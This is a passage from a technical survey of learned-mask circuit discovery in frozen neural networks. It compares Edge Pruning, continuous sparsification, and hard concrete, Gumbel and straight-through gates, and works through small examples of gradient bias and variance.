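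After training, closing a block or head also closes every gate inside it. This changes the reported size of the circuit but not its output, because a closed block already passes on only the altered prompt's activation.

The table compares the method with Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. Its edge figures are based on the assumption that all components kept by multi-granular pruning are connected.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | Feed-forward blocks removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
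|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| | multi-granular | 76.4% | 50% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| | multi-granular | 77.8% | 75% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Years | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| | multi-granular | 93.8% | 50% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

Multi-granular pruning removes many more components than Edge Pruning at about the same accuracy. But its smaller circuits are less faithful on names and pronouns, where their KL divergence is about three and five times as high, respectively. Counting components also favours multi-granular pruning, because a whole feed-forward block counts as kept in an Edge Pruning circuit if even one of its edges survives.

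Haider and colleagues report that their method uses 6.3 GB of memory and takes 350 seconds, against 33.4 GB and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues published the same 2,756-second figure for an H100, while Haider and colleagues mainly used a slower A100, so the two times may come from different hardware. The lower memory use let Haider and colleagues search Llama-3.1-8B on one 40 GB GPU. On Llama-3.2-1B, five random seeds gave highly consistent sets of attention heads, although agreement is easier to reach for heads than for single edges. The main disadvantage is that the method identifies which components matter but not which of them exchange information.

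### Does noise keep gates away from the middle?

A common explanation for using hard concrete gates is that their noise discourages values between 0 and 1. Li and Janson write that training gate values directly can get stuck at a local minimum between these values, and that Louizos and colleagues sample the gates to avoid this.

There is a sound argument for this in some cases. For the head whose partial ablation raises the loss by (1 − z)², with λ = 0.8, a steady gate at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. A hard concrete gate with log α = 0 also averages 0.5, but its samples have a variance of about 0.15, which adds directly to the average loss and brings it to 0.40. With the expected L0 penalty, the total is about 1.1, which is worse than keeping the head (0.8) or removing it (1). The noise is only part of the cause, because a steady gate at 0.5 with the same penalty would total about 0.9, which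 is also worse than keeping the head.

The effect also depends on the shape of the loss. If partial ablation raised the loss by 1 − z² instead, the noise would lower the average loss at middle values of z by the same 0.15. But that curve has no minimum in the middle where a noise-free gate could get stuck, so noise does discourage middle values where they are a problem.

The experiments provide only indirect support. The circuits found by Bhaskar and colleagues and by Haider and colleagues still work after rounding, which suggests that most gates ended near 0 or 1 or that rounding the others did little harm. Either outcome could be due to the size penalty rather than the noise. Bhaskar and colleagues also searched for a rounding threshold that would give the right number of edges, and it usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. This search would have been unnecessary if every gate had ended at exactly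 0 or 1, because any threshold in that range would have given the same circuit.

The noise doesn't prevent partial ablation during training either, since two thirds of samples at log α = 0 are fractional with the standard settings. Bhaskar and colleagues give a different formula, which multiplies the noise by 2/3 instead of dividing by it and leaves log α unscaled. If their code uses this formula, about 95% of samples at log α = 0 are fractional, yet the method still found good circuits. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) even changed the distribution so that a gate can equal exactly 0 but never exactly 1.

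Isolating the effect of the noise would require training the same gates on the same frozen model with the same penalty, once with noise and once without. None of these circuit studies reports that comparison. Li and Janson compare hard concrete gates with gates sampled from a different distribution, so both versions are noisy.

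## Continuous sparsification: sigmoid masks sharpened during training

Savarese and colleagues developed *continuous sparsification* to compress image classifiers. During training, it computes the mask with a sigmoid that gradually grows steeper, without random noise or a hard step. Several interpretability studies have since used it on frozen models.

### The method

Every component gets a gate parameter s, and its gate is z = σ(βs), where β is the sharpness. Training minimises

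loss + λ · (σ(βs₁) + σ(βs₂) + … + σ(βsₙ))

This is an L1 penalty, so it counts the kept components only once the gates are binary. The sharpness starts at 1 and rises exponentially to a final value β_max. At step t out of T, it is

β = β_max^(t/T)

With a β_max of 200 and 90 epochs of training, β grows by about 6% per epoch. At the end, the sigmoid is replaced by a step function that keeps every component with s above 0 and removes the rest.

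This is a continuation method, which starts with an easy, smooth problem and gradually turns it into the hard one. The exponential schedule leaves only β_max to tune. Savarese and colleagues found in their experiments that a sharpness of 500 was enough for 32-bit arithmetic to round every gate to exactly 0 or 1. They usually stopped at 200 and applied the step function.

### When a gate stops learning

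By the chain rule, the gradient for one gate parameter is

(∂L/∂z + λ) · βσ(βs)(1 − σ(βs))

where L is the loss. The last factor is the slope of the gate with respect to s. For a gate parameter of s = 0.05, it changes as follows:

| Sharpness β | Gate σ(βs) | Slope βσ(βs)(1 − σ(βs)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.924 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 0.99995 | 0.009 |

At β = 1 the gate is about half open, and a small change in s can still move it across the threshold. As β increases, the slope rises to a peak of about 4.5 near β = 31. By β = 200 the slope is almost 400 times smaller than at β = 50, so the gradient can barely move the gate.

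Gates further from zero freeze sooner, so clear decisions become final earlier in training than close ones. At s = 0.3 the slope peaks near β = 5, and by β = 50 it is only 0.00002. On a 90-epoch schedule ending at β = 200, this peak comes at about epoch 28, while the peak for the gate closer to zero comes at about epoch 58.

How firmly a gate freezes depends on the optimiser. Savarese and colleagues mostly used gradient descent with momentum, whose steps are proportional to the slope. Adam rescales its steps, so a gradually shrinking slope should slow the gate much less.

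Freezing is a problem when pruning in several rounds, which Savarese and colleagues did to find *winning tickets*, small subnetworks that can be retrained from near the start of training without losing accuracy. At the start of each round, they reset β to 1. They also reset s to its starting value for kept weights and multiplied it by the final β for removed weights. With a final β of 200, an s of −0.05 becomes −10, which keeps the gate nearly closed even at β = 1.

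### Comparison with random gates

Savarese and colleagues had two main objections to random gates. The network's output can change drastically between forward passes because each pass uses a different mask. After training, the random gates must also be replaced with a single fixed mask, which can differ in size and accuracy from the sampled ones. With a sigmoid gate, one forward and one backward pass give the exact gradient of the softened objective on a batch, and the final mask should be close to the one used at the end of training. The extra parameters made training about 10% slower.

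They tested this by pruning individual weights from ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Continuous sparsification could remove 94.4% of the weights while staying within 2% of the original accuracy, compared with 86.0% for gradual magnitude pruning and only 13.6% for the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues.

The result for hard concrete gates probably understates what they can do. The networks trained at an initial learning rate of 0.1, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues later found that hard concrete gates barely change at this rate. Savarese and colleagues did improve the method's results drastically by sampling several masks and keeping the best, because the usual rule for fixing the gates gave accuracy close to random guessing at high sparsity.

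Another of their experiments is closer to circuit search because the weights stayed frozen, although at random values. The task was to find a mask that would make an untrained six-layer network classify CIFAR-10 images. Continuous sparsification reached 75% accuracy with a quarter of the weights or fewer. The alternative, random on/off gates with straight-through gradients, found no competitive mask with fewer than half the weights. It also needed a learning rate of 100 because its gate parameters hardly changed at ordinary rates.

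### The starting value largely sets the size

Continuous sparsification offers no direct way to set how many components remain. On ResNet-20, Savarese and colleagues varied λ, the final sharpness β_max and the starting value of s in turn. Changing λ between 0 and 10⁻⁸ had little effect on sparsity or accuracy. A β_max of 200 gave better accuracy than 50, but whether it raised or lowered sparsity depended on the other settings. Only the starting value, which they varied from −0.3 to 0.3, had a strong and consistent effect, with lower values leaving fewer weights. They suggest a binary search over starting values to reach a chosen size.

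The penalty had little influence at these settings. With λ = 10⁻⁸ and their learning rate and momentum, it could lower a gate parameter by at most about 0.003 over 85 epochs, far less than most of the starting values they tried in magnitude. Most of the pruning came from sharpening. A gate that starts at s = −0.2 has a value of 0.45, which falls toward 0 as β rises if s doesn't change. The sign of the starting value therefore determines whether a gate ends up open or closed, unless the loss pushes s across zero.

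In a frozen model, the starting value also determines how much of the model is ablated when the search begins. At s = 0.05 and β = 1, every gate is at 0.51, so every component starts about half ablated. Early gradients are therefore computed with the model in a state it never had during its own training. If s stays fixed, the gates open to 0.92 by β = 50. The thresholded gates of Gao and colleagues, in contrast, start with the model intact.

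### *Break It Down*: subnetworks for parts of a task

Interpretability researchers adopted the method largely because of its pruning results. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) chose it over random gates because Savarese and colleagues had reported sparser and more accurate subnetworks. The *NeuroSurgeon* toolkit offers both continuous sparsification and hard concrete masks.

*Break It Down* tests whether a network that learns a combined rule implements the rule's parts separately. In one task, the network receives four images and must pick the one that breaks a rule, such as that one shape must be inside another and touching it. Lepori and colleagues trained image classifiers and small BERT models on such tasks, froze the weights, and learned a mask over them for each part of the rule. If the parts are separate, the subnetwork for "inside" should do well on examples that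 depend on "inside" and worse on those that depend on "touching". Deleting that subnetwork should reverse the pattern.

They set β_max to 200 and λ to 10⁻⁸, and trained each mask for 90 epochs with Adam. For each pairing of a trained model with a part of a rule, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value (from −0.05 to 0.1) and the layer where masking began. The whole search took about 2,448 GPU-hours.

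Many models showed the expected pattern, but the way settings were selected favoured it. Among the settings whose subnetworks had at least 90% accuracy, Lepori and colleagues chose the one where deleting the subnetwork caused the most selective damage on validation data. The final results come from new runs with these settings, so they are evidence that some mask separates the two parts, but not that a typical search would find one. In a control with randomly initialised models, three of the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, did not differ significantly from chance structure in a random network, while the other results did.

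### Circuit probing

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, the same researchers (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used the method to test for intermediate variables, quantities that a model might compute on the way to its answer. They put gates on the neurons of a single attention or feed-forward block. The loss rewards masks that make the block's outputs similar for inputs that share a value of the variable and different for inputs that don't, and it doesn't involve the model's predictions. They then used a simple classifier to test whether the masked block's outputs on new inputs separate by value.

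All gate parameters started at 0, and β rose to 200 over 90 epochs. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. The penalty weight λ was 10⁻⁶ for one-layer models, 10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 small and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 medium, because larger layers have more gates.

In the first experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to compute a² − b² modulo 113. It could do this by squaring both numbers, or by multiplying a + b by a − b. The table shows the results for its attention block.

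| Variable | Classifier accuracy | Parameters in circuit | Model accuracy without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The search returned an empty circuit for both variables that the model didn't seem to use, partly because of the gates' starting value. A gate parameter that starts exactly at the threshold drops below it with only a slight net push from the penalty, so a component stays only if keeping it lowers the loss. Adam also lets a weak penalty move gates that the loss hardly affects.

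The drops in accuracy are less informative, since deleting half of a block would damage most models. In another experiment, the model had to compute a² + b, which doesn't involve b². Deleting the circuit for b² still destroyed the model's performance, even though that circuit scored only 54.9% on the classifier test, where chance is 50%. Lepori and colleagues therefore count the damage as evidence only if the circuit also passes the classifier test.

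The test on GPT-2 small had a better control. They looked for neurons that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between "is" and "are". Deleting the circuit in the attention block of layer 6 made these choices much worse, while deleting equally large random sets of other neurons did not. On GPT-2 medium, they found no circuit for this task.

### Ten string-edit tasks

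Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, moved the gates from weights to activations. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations, such as copying, reversing or repeating a string of symbols, then searched for a circuit for each. Each number output by an attention or feed-forward module has its own gate, for a total of 15,360. A closed gate replaces the activation with its average on that task. The loss falls as the circuit's predicted probabilities get closer to the full model's.

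The mask searches for the six operations on single strings used β_max = 200, λ = 10⁻⁴, a starting value of 0.05 and 500 epochs. For the four operations on pairs of strings, β_max ranged from 100 to 300 and the starting value was 0 or 0.05. Together, the searches took about 4,700 GPU-hours, including tuning and failed runs.

With these larger penalties, λ did control the size of the circuit:

| λ | Copy: activations kept | Copy: KL divergence | Repeat: activations kept | Repeat: KL divergence |
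|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.2% | 4.180 | 1.7% | 4.478 |
| 10⁻³ | 10.5% | 0.687 | 13.5% | 0.737 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.3% | 0.120 | 19.9% | 0.121 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 16.2% | 0.015 | 32.4% | 0.026 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 29.8% | 0.001 | 64.8% | 0.013 |

The method also recovered every neuron of four small transformers compiled from known programs. Those searches started at s = 1, where a gate is 73% open.

Mondorf and colleagues report that different random seeds produced five identical circuits for one operation, which puts the second string before the first. Edge Pruning's circuits varied much more between seeds. Edges are harder to reproduce than activations, but Mondorf and colleagues' results were probably also more consistent because their method adds no noise. All the gate parameters start at the same value and no gates are sampled, so little besides the order of the data changes between runs. A repeatable search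 can still miss other circuits that work equally well. When Mondorf and colleagues switched from mean to zero ablation, they got circuits of similar size but notably different contents.

Binary masks also make it possible to combine circuits by taking their union. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but their union performed it with 78% accuracy. Other unions reduced accuracy. For example, the echo circuit scored 93% on echo, but only 6% after Mondorf and colleagues added the circuit for reversing.

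### Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 9B

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so circuits of neurons are hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally matching one concept. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, puts gates on these features in a model with about nine billion parameters.

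Earlier work needed three autoencoders at every layer. The Gemma team used only four in the whole model, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Their prompts all followed templates, so they could learn a separate mask for each token position and replace a removed feature with its average at that position. They trained the masks to make the circuit favor the right answer over the wrong one by as much as the full model does. The report does not give the values of β or λ.

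The learned masks were more faithful than those chosen by integrated gradients, which scores each feature separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones. One learned circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. On a task about looking up a name in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance. Across masks trained with ten different penalties, the features of smaller circuits were nearly always present in larger ones.

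The dictionary circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, which suggested a way to make the model answer incorrectly. The team wrote a dictionary in which the requested name appeared as a value instead of a key. Python would report an error, but the model assigned a probability of only 8% to an error and 66% to a number.

Commenters questioned what was new about the method and why it worked. One pointed out that Conmy and colleagues had already tried learned masks and found them about as good as ACDC. The team replied that Conmy and colleagues had measured overlap with hand-found circuits instead of faithfulness, and that using autoencoder features probably explained most of the difference. Another commenter noted that the report didn't cite Edge Pruning, which left applying the method to autoencoder features as the main innovation.

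The same commenter objected to skipping layers because, in the extreme case, a single autoencoder at the last layer could reproduce the model's behaviour without revealing how the model computes anything. The team agreed that their circuits can miss how and when the model computes a feature, but argued that knowing which features matter at a few bottlenecks is still useful. They also agreed that they needed to compare different numbers of autoencoders. The commenter later said their initial reaction had been too negative, because scaling this kind of search to a large model was a notable achievement.

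A third commenter compared the L1 penalty to lasso regression, which tends to pick one representative from a group of strongly interacting variables or miss the group entirely. The same problem would affect any learned mask with such a penalty. The experiments support training all gates together over ranking features separately, but they don't compare sharpened sigmoids with other learned masks, such as hard concrete or thresholded gates.

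### Gates that settle in the middle

The main weakness of continuous sparsification comes from its lack of noise. If the sum of the loss and penalty is lowest with a gate at 0.6, no noise pushes the gate away from that value, and the search may never run the model with that component fully on or off.

Sharpening does not remove this preference. Savarese and colleagues point out that their objective becomes the L0 problem if β goes to infinity before the minimisation. But at any finite β, each gate value between 0 and 1 can still be reached with some s, so the best gate values are the same at β = 200 as at β = 1. A gate of 0.6 requires s = 0.405 at β = 1 and s = 0.002 at β = 200. As β rises, gradient updates can keep the gate's value constant by moving s towards zero.

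As β increases, it becomes harder for a gate to stay at an intermediate value. At β = 200, a gate parameter has to be within 0.01 of zero for the gate to stay between 0.12 and 0.88. A single large update can move the parameter out of this range, and the gate may then freeze because the slope there is much smaller. If the gate stays at 0.6, the final step function rounds it up to 1. In neither case has the search measured the component's marginal ablation gap with the other gates at their final values.

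In compression, further training can repair some of the damage from making the mask binary. Savarese and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned networks for 40 epochs after fixing the mask, but this isn't possible for a circuit in a frozen model. Even when the weights can adapt, having many intermediate gates late in training causes a large error when they become binary, according to *SparseForge* (2026), a method for pruning language models. It therefore pushes gates towards 0 or 1 during training, and without this push the masks stayed far from binary. *SafeSeek* (2026), which searches for safety-related circuits, rejects plain sigmoid masks because rounding them after training makes the tested circuit different from the trained one.

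Research on networks built from logic gates gives mixed evidence on whether noise would help. These networks learn a soft mixture of logical operations at each node, then round it to a single operation. Noise can make this rounding safer without leading to the right selection. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that adding Gumbel noice left virtually no difference in accuracy between the soft network and the final one. But in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), soft choices that were gradually sharpened reached 100% accuracy, while hard Gumbel samples with straight-through gradients settled early on a poor choice and stopped at 88.5%.

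A sharpened sigmoid can also be combined with hard gates. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this to select attention heads in a frozen language model. Each forward pass switches on only the k heads with the highest scores, and the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid whose sharpness rises from 1 to 10. No head is ever partly on during training, but the gradient has the bias of the straight-through estimator.

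## Gradient bias and variance compared on small examples

Published circuit searches differ in too many ways to isolate the effects of noise, hard steps or temperature. On a loss with a few gates, one can calculate each effect and compare the result with the right answer.

### The exact gradient

Suppose gate k is on with probability θₖ, independently of the others. We can split the expected loss by the state of that gate:

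E[L] = θₖ · E[L with gate k on] + (1 − θₖ) · E[L with gate k off]

Neither average on the right depends on θₖ, because the gates are independent. The derivative is therefore

∂E[L]/∂θₖ = E[L with gate k on − L with gate k off]

This is the marginal ablation gap, averaged over the settings of the other gates. Li and Janson use this identity as the target for circuit search. Let G be the average increase in loss when the component is off. With a penalty of λ per component, the full derivative is λ − G, so exact gradient descent raises θₖ if G is above λ and lowers it if G is below λ.

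Backpropagation does not compute G. It computes the slope ∂L/∂z at the gate's current value, while the gap depends on the whole path from 0 to 1:

L(1) − L(0) = average of ∂L/∂z over all z between 0 and 1

If the loss is linear in z, its slope at any point equals the gap. This holds even if the loss contains products of different gates, as long as it is linear in each one. If the loss is curved, a gradient based on the slope at one point is generally biased.

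Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, also conclude that the straight-through estimator has little bias in simulations of many interacting individuals if the quantity of interest is nearly linear in the random choices. Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, derive the estimator for networks of random on/off units by replacing exact differences with linear approximations.

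### One gate with a curved loss

Take the head whose partial ablation raises the loss by (1 − z)², now with λ = 0.5. Removing it raises the loss by 1, so G = 1 and the head should stay fully on. None of these three gates settles at fully on:

- A noise-free sigmoid gate moves until the slope balances the penalty. This happens when 2(1 − z) = 0.5, or z = 0.75. The total there is 0.44, lower than the 0.5 for a head that is fully on.
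- A sampled hard gate with straight-through gradients has a slope of 0 when it is on and −2 when it is off. The average slope is −2(1 − θ), which balances the penalty at θ = 0.75.
- A thresholded gate has a total slope of +0.5 when on and −1.5 when off. Its parameter therefore falls by 0.5 units per step while the gate is on and rises by 1.5 while it is off. The gate ends up on for about three steps out of four.

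A final threshold at 0.5 keeps the head for the noise-free and sampled gates. The thresholded gate has about a one in four chance of being off when training stops.

A hard concrete gate with the standard settings does better on this loss. If its parameter log α starts at 0 or above, the gate opens fully. The penalty is already at 83% of its maximum when log α = 0, so closing the gate partway reduces the penalty only slightly.

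The thresholded gate flips because its gradient would be zero at 0.75, but the gate can only be 0 or 1. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) gives the same explanation for rounded weights, using the loss ½(round(w) − 0.7)². The estimated gradient is −0.7 when w rounds to 0 and +0.3 when it rounds to 1, so the weight keeps crossing the rounding boundary. Nagel and colleagues found that the frequency of these flips depends on the distance between the ideal value and the nearest allowed one. In the gate example, that distance is 0.25, and the gate is off in a quarter of the steps. With λ = 0.2, the ideal value would be 0.9 and the gate would be off in a tenth of the steps.

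Flipping also affects other gates. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* includes a two-parameter example in which one oscillating parameter adds substantial variance to the other's gradient. A thresholded mask can therefore have noisy gradients even though it uses no random numbers.

### When a threshold at 0.5 fails

Rounding at 0.5 gave the right answer above because the loss was quadratic. For any quadratic loss, the slope at the midpoint and the mean of the two end slopes both equal the average slope from 0 to 1. For other losses, these three numbers differ.

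Suppose partial ablation raises the loss by (1 − z)⁴ and λ = 0.6. The component is then almost as useful at half strength as at full strength, since a gate at 0.5 raises the loss by only 0.06. It should stay, because removing it raises the loss by 1, while keeping it adds a penalty of 0.6. But the noise-free gate settles where 4(1 − z)³ = 0.6, at z = 0.47. A threshold at 0.5 therefore removes the component, and the total ends at 1 instead of 0.6.

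The sampled gate settles at θ = 0.85 on the same loss, and the thresholded gate is on 85% of the time. Both favour the right decision here, but they would also favour keeping the component at penalties too high to justify it. The table shows the highest λ at which each type of gate favours keeping the component.

| Gate | What λ is compared with | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | average slope from 0 to 1 | 1 |
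| Noise-free, rounded at 0.5 | slope at the midpoint | 0.5 |
| Sampled or thresholded, straight-through | mean of the slopes at 0 and 1 | 2 |
| Hard concrete, starting at log α = 0 | weighted average over fractional samples | about 1.5 |

On this loss, noise-free gates remove too much and the other relaxations keep too much. For example, a noise-free search drops a component it should keep when λ is 0.8, while a straight-through search tends to keep one it should drop when λ is 1.8.

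A loss can also curve the other way, so that a component helps little until it is near full strength. The outcome then depends on the gate's starting value. Suppose the loss is 1 − z² and λ = 1.5. The component should be removed, because G is 1, which is less than λ. The slope at z = 1 is −2, which outweighs the penalty, so a thresholded gate that starts on stays on. A sampled gate that starts at θ = 0.9 has an average slope of −1.8 and also moves towards fully on. If it started at θ = 0.5, it would correctly move towards off.

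### Noise from a hundred other gates

REINFORCE, also called the *score-function estimator*, has none of these biases because it uses only the value of the loss, never its slope. For each sampled mask, its estimate for gate k is

L · (zₖ/θₖ − (1 − zₖ)/(1 − θₖ))

The expression in brackets is the derivative of the log-probability of the gate's sampled state. It is positive when the gate is on and negative when it is off. The estimate, averaged over many masks, equals the exact gradient for any shape of loss.

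The disadvantage is high variance. Suppose there are 100 gates, each on with probability 0.5, and every component that is off adds 1 to the loss. The true derivative for each gate is −1. A typical mask has a loss of about 50, and the expression in brackets is either +2 or −2, so a single estimate is close to +100 or −100. These estimates average to −1 because the loss averages 49.5 when gate k is on and 50.5 when it is off, and (2 × 49.5 − 2 × 50.5) / 2 = −1.

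The standard deviation of one estimate is about 100. Subtracting the mean loss of 50 from L before multiplying reduces this to about 10. The subtraction doesn't change the average estimate, because the expression in brackets averages zero. Estimating the derivative to within about 0.1 still requires around 10,000 masks, compared with a million without the subtraction.

Almost all the remaining noise comes from the other 99 gates, whose random settings change the loss by about 5 from one mask to the next. Li and Janson report the same problem for circuits, where most of the variance in an edge's estimate comes from which other edges are in the sample, and the resulting estimates are poor. Even with the mean subtracted, the standard deviation in this example grows with the square root of the number of gates. With 32,491 gates, one for each edge in GPT-2 small, it would be about 180.

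Estimators based on slopes avoid this noise. In the example, the slope with respect to every gate is −1 for every mask, so sampled hard gates with straight-through gradients always give exactly −1. This advantage depends on the loss being a simple sum. If components interact, the slope for one gate depends on the other gates, and sampling them adds variance again.

Plain REINFORCE is a poor choice in published comparisons, but its ranking against basic straight-through training varies between them. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, trained generative models of handwritten digits with binary hidden variables. The table shows the models' losses, where lower is better.

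| Estimator | 20 images per batch | 200 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Gumbel samples | 98.2 | 96.4 |
| Hard Gumbel samples, straight-through | 100.7 | 97.1 |
| Basic straight-through | 105.5 | 103.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running mean subtracted | 202.6 | 121.4 |

REINFORCE benefited most from larger batches, as one would expect if variance was its main problem. In a similar experiment by Jang and colleagues, it reached a loss of 112.2, slightly better than the 116.0 from basic straight-through training. They had normalised the variance of its learning signal, which they found necessary for competitive results. An unbiased estimator can therefore beat a biased one if its variance is reduced enough.

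### Redundant components and components that need each other

Interactions between components affect the estimators differently. Consider two pairs of heads:

- In the redundant pair, the loss rises by 1 only if both heads are off, so L = (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂).
- In the cooperating pair, the loss rises by 1 unless both heads are on, so L = 1 − z₁z₂.

Both losses are linear in each gate, so curvature causes no bias here. The exact derivative for the first head is −(1 − θ₂) in the redundant pair and −θ₂ in the cooperating pair. The table shows the estimates when every gate is on with probability 0.9, or set to 0.9 if noise-free. The thresholded gates are all on. Standard deviations are in brackets.

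| Estimator | Redundant pair | Cooperating pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Thresholded | 0 | −1 |
| Noise-free | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Sampled hard gates, straight-through | −0.1 (0.3) | −0.9 (0.3) |
| REINFORCE | −0.1 (1.0) | −0.9 (3.0) |

The thresholded estimate differs from the exact one because it uses a single setting of the other gate instead of averaging over its settings. The noise-free gate gives the correct average without sampling, because a gate of 0.9 has the same effect on these losses as a head that is on 90% of the time. In a real transformer this is only approximately true, because a mixed activation passes through normalisation, softmax and other nonlinear functions.

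Even with an exact gradient, training can fail to select one of two redundant heads. With λ = 0.2, the best solution keeps one head, for a total loss of 0.2. If both gates start at 0.9, the penalty lowers them together until they reach 0.8, where the gradient for each is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. This equilibrium is unstable: if one gate is at 0.81 and the other at 0.79, the higher one rises and the lower one falls until only one head remains.

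Sampling noise quickly upsets this balance. Without noise, gates that start at the same value can separate only because of small differences between the heads or the order of the data. If rising sharpness freezes both gates before they separate, the final step function keeps both heads, for a total of 0.4.

For the cooperating pair, the main danger is losing both heads. With λ = 0.3, keeping both gives a total of 0.6 and removing both gives 1. The exact derivative with respect to θ₁ is 0.3 − θ₂, and the other is symmetric, so the gates rise together if they both start at 0.9 and fall together if they both start at 0.2. Thresholded gates keep the pair if both start on. If both are off, each gate's slope is zero, so only the penalty acts and the pair never returns. This is a good reason to start a search with all components on.

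### The temperature trade-off

Gumbel gates have a further bias, even when the loss is linear. Suppose a gate has θ = 0.5 and removing its component raises the loss linearly by G. The exact derivative with respect to the gate parameter is −0.25G, because θ(1 − θ) = 0.25. The Gumbel estimate is −G · s(1 − s)/τ, where s is the soft sample and τ the temperature. The table compares the average of s(1 − s)/τ with the exact value of 0.25.

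| Temperature τ | Average factor | Standard deviation | G needed to balance the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 | 1.50λ |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 | 1.16λ |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 | 1.01λ |

The last column matters for selection because the usual penalty, λ · σ(log α), has exactly the right slope of 0.25λ, while the estimated benefit of the component at τ = 1 is a third too small. This makes the penalty too strong by comparison. A component with G = 1.2λ should stay, but its probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.22, and a threshold at 0.5 removes it. If the gate started at θ = 0.9, the component would stay, because the estimate is slightly too large there.

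This error affects both soft and hard samples, because both use the soft sample's slope in the backward pass. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which trains image generators with soft embeddings, analyses hard Gumbel samples with straight-through gradients to contrast them with its own method. It separates the temperature error from the error caused by the difference between the hard sample and its soft substitute. It attributes the temperature error to the average soft sample not being equal to the true probability.

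Quera-Bofarull and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a random walk of 50 steps, where each step goes up with probability 0.4 and down otherwise. The exact derivative of the average position after t steps with respect to this probability is 2t. At τ = 0.1, the Gumbel estimates averaged close to this value, but single estimates varied widely. At τ = 1, the estimates were tightly clustered, but their average moved further from the exact value with every step. A temperature of 0.5 kept both errors small. Because the position is a sum of steps, curvature cannot explain the growing error at τ = 1. By the calculation used for the table, the average at that temperature should be about a third too small.

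When the loss is curved, temperature also determines which slopes the estimate uses. On the earlier loss (1 − z)² with λ = 0.5, a hard Gumbel gate trained at τ = 1 settles at a probability of about 0.73, near the 0.75 of the basic straight-through gate. At τ = 0.5, it turns fully on. As in the earlier Gumbel example, a lower temperature gives the slopes at z = 0 and z = 1 more nearly equal weight.

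Softening one unit reduces the variance of its own gradient but also adds bias to the gradients of all the others (*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, 2025). In a mask, the search therefore measures a component's effect while many other components are partly ablated. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) separates this error from the error that a single relaxed variable has on its own. It also relates the trade-off between bias and variance to how the gate's value changes with the random number used to sample it. A straight-line rise gives low variance, and a step gives low bias.

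One can measure how much of the damage at low temperatures comes from variance. Paulus and colleagues trained a model to evaluate short nested expressions, such as the maximum of several numbers, while choosing how to group the symbols. They used hard Gumbel samples. For comparison, they averaged the backward slope over 1,000 noise draws that all gave the same hard sample, which lowers the estimator's variance without changing its mean.

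| Temperature | Accuracy, one noise draw | Accuracy, 1,000 noise draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| 0.1 | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| 0.01 | 38.8% | 66.5% |

Since both versions have the same bias at a given temperature, variance must explain why accuracy fell to 38.8%. In the second column, lowering the temperature barely helped once the variance was small, so the bias at τ = 1 did little harm on this task. Bias could do more harm in a mask search, where a modest error in one gate's gradient is enough to move a borderline component across the threshold.

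The best temperature depends on how noisy the gradient estimate is. In experiments with handwritten digits, the best models had an average temperature of 0.65 when trained with one noise draw and 0.35 when trained with 1,000. Larger batches also reduce this noise, so a search with large batches can probably use a lower temperature. *REBAR* (2017) advised tuning the temperature to balance bias and variance, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) still describes the same trade-off for hard Gumbel samples.

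### Comparing estimates with the true gradient

Shekhovtsov and colleagues measured the error from both bias and variance in a classifier with three layers of five random binary units, small enough that they could compute the exact gradient by going through every combination of unit values. As they averaged more samples, the error of the unbiased estimators kept shrinking, while the error of the biased ones levelled off. With few samples, the biased estimators could be more accurate. A single sample from their proposed method, which has a small bias, was about as accurate as 1,000 samples from ARM, an advanced unbiased estimator.

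The comparison also tested whether the estimates pointed in a direction that would lower the loss. Some strongly biased estimators consistently pointed in a direction that would not. Some high-variance estimators pointed the right way on average, but their individual estimates were often wrong. Averaging more samples would reduce the variance but not the bias.

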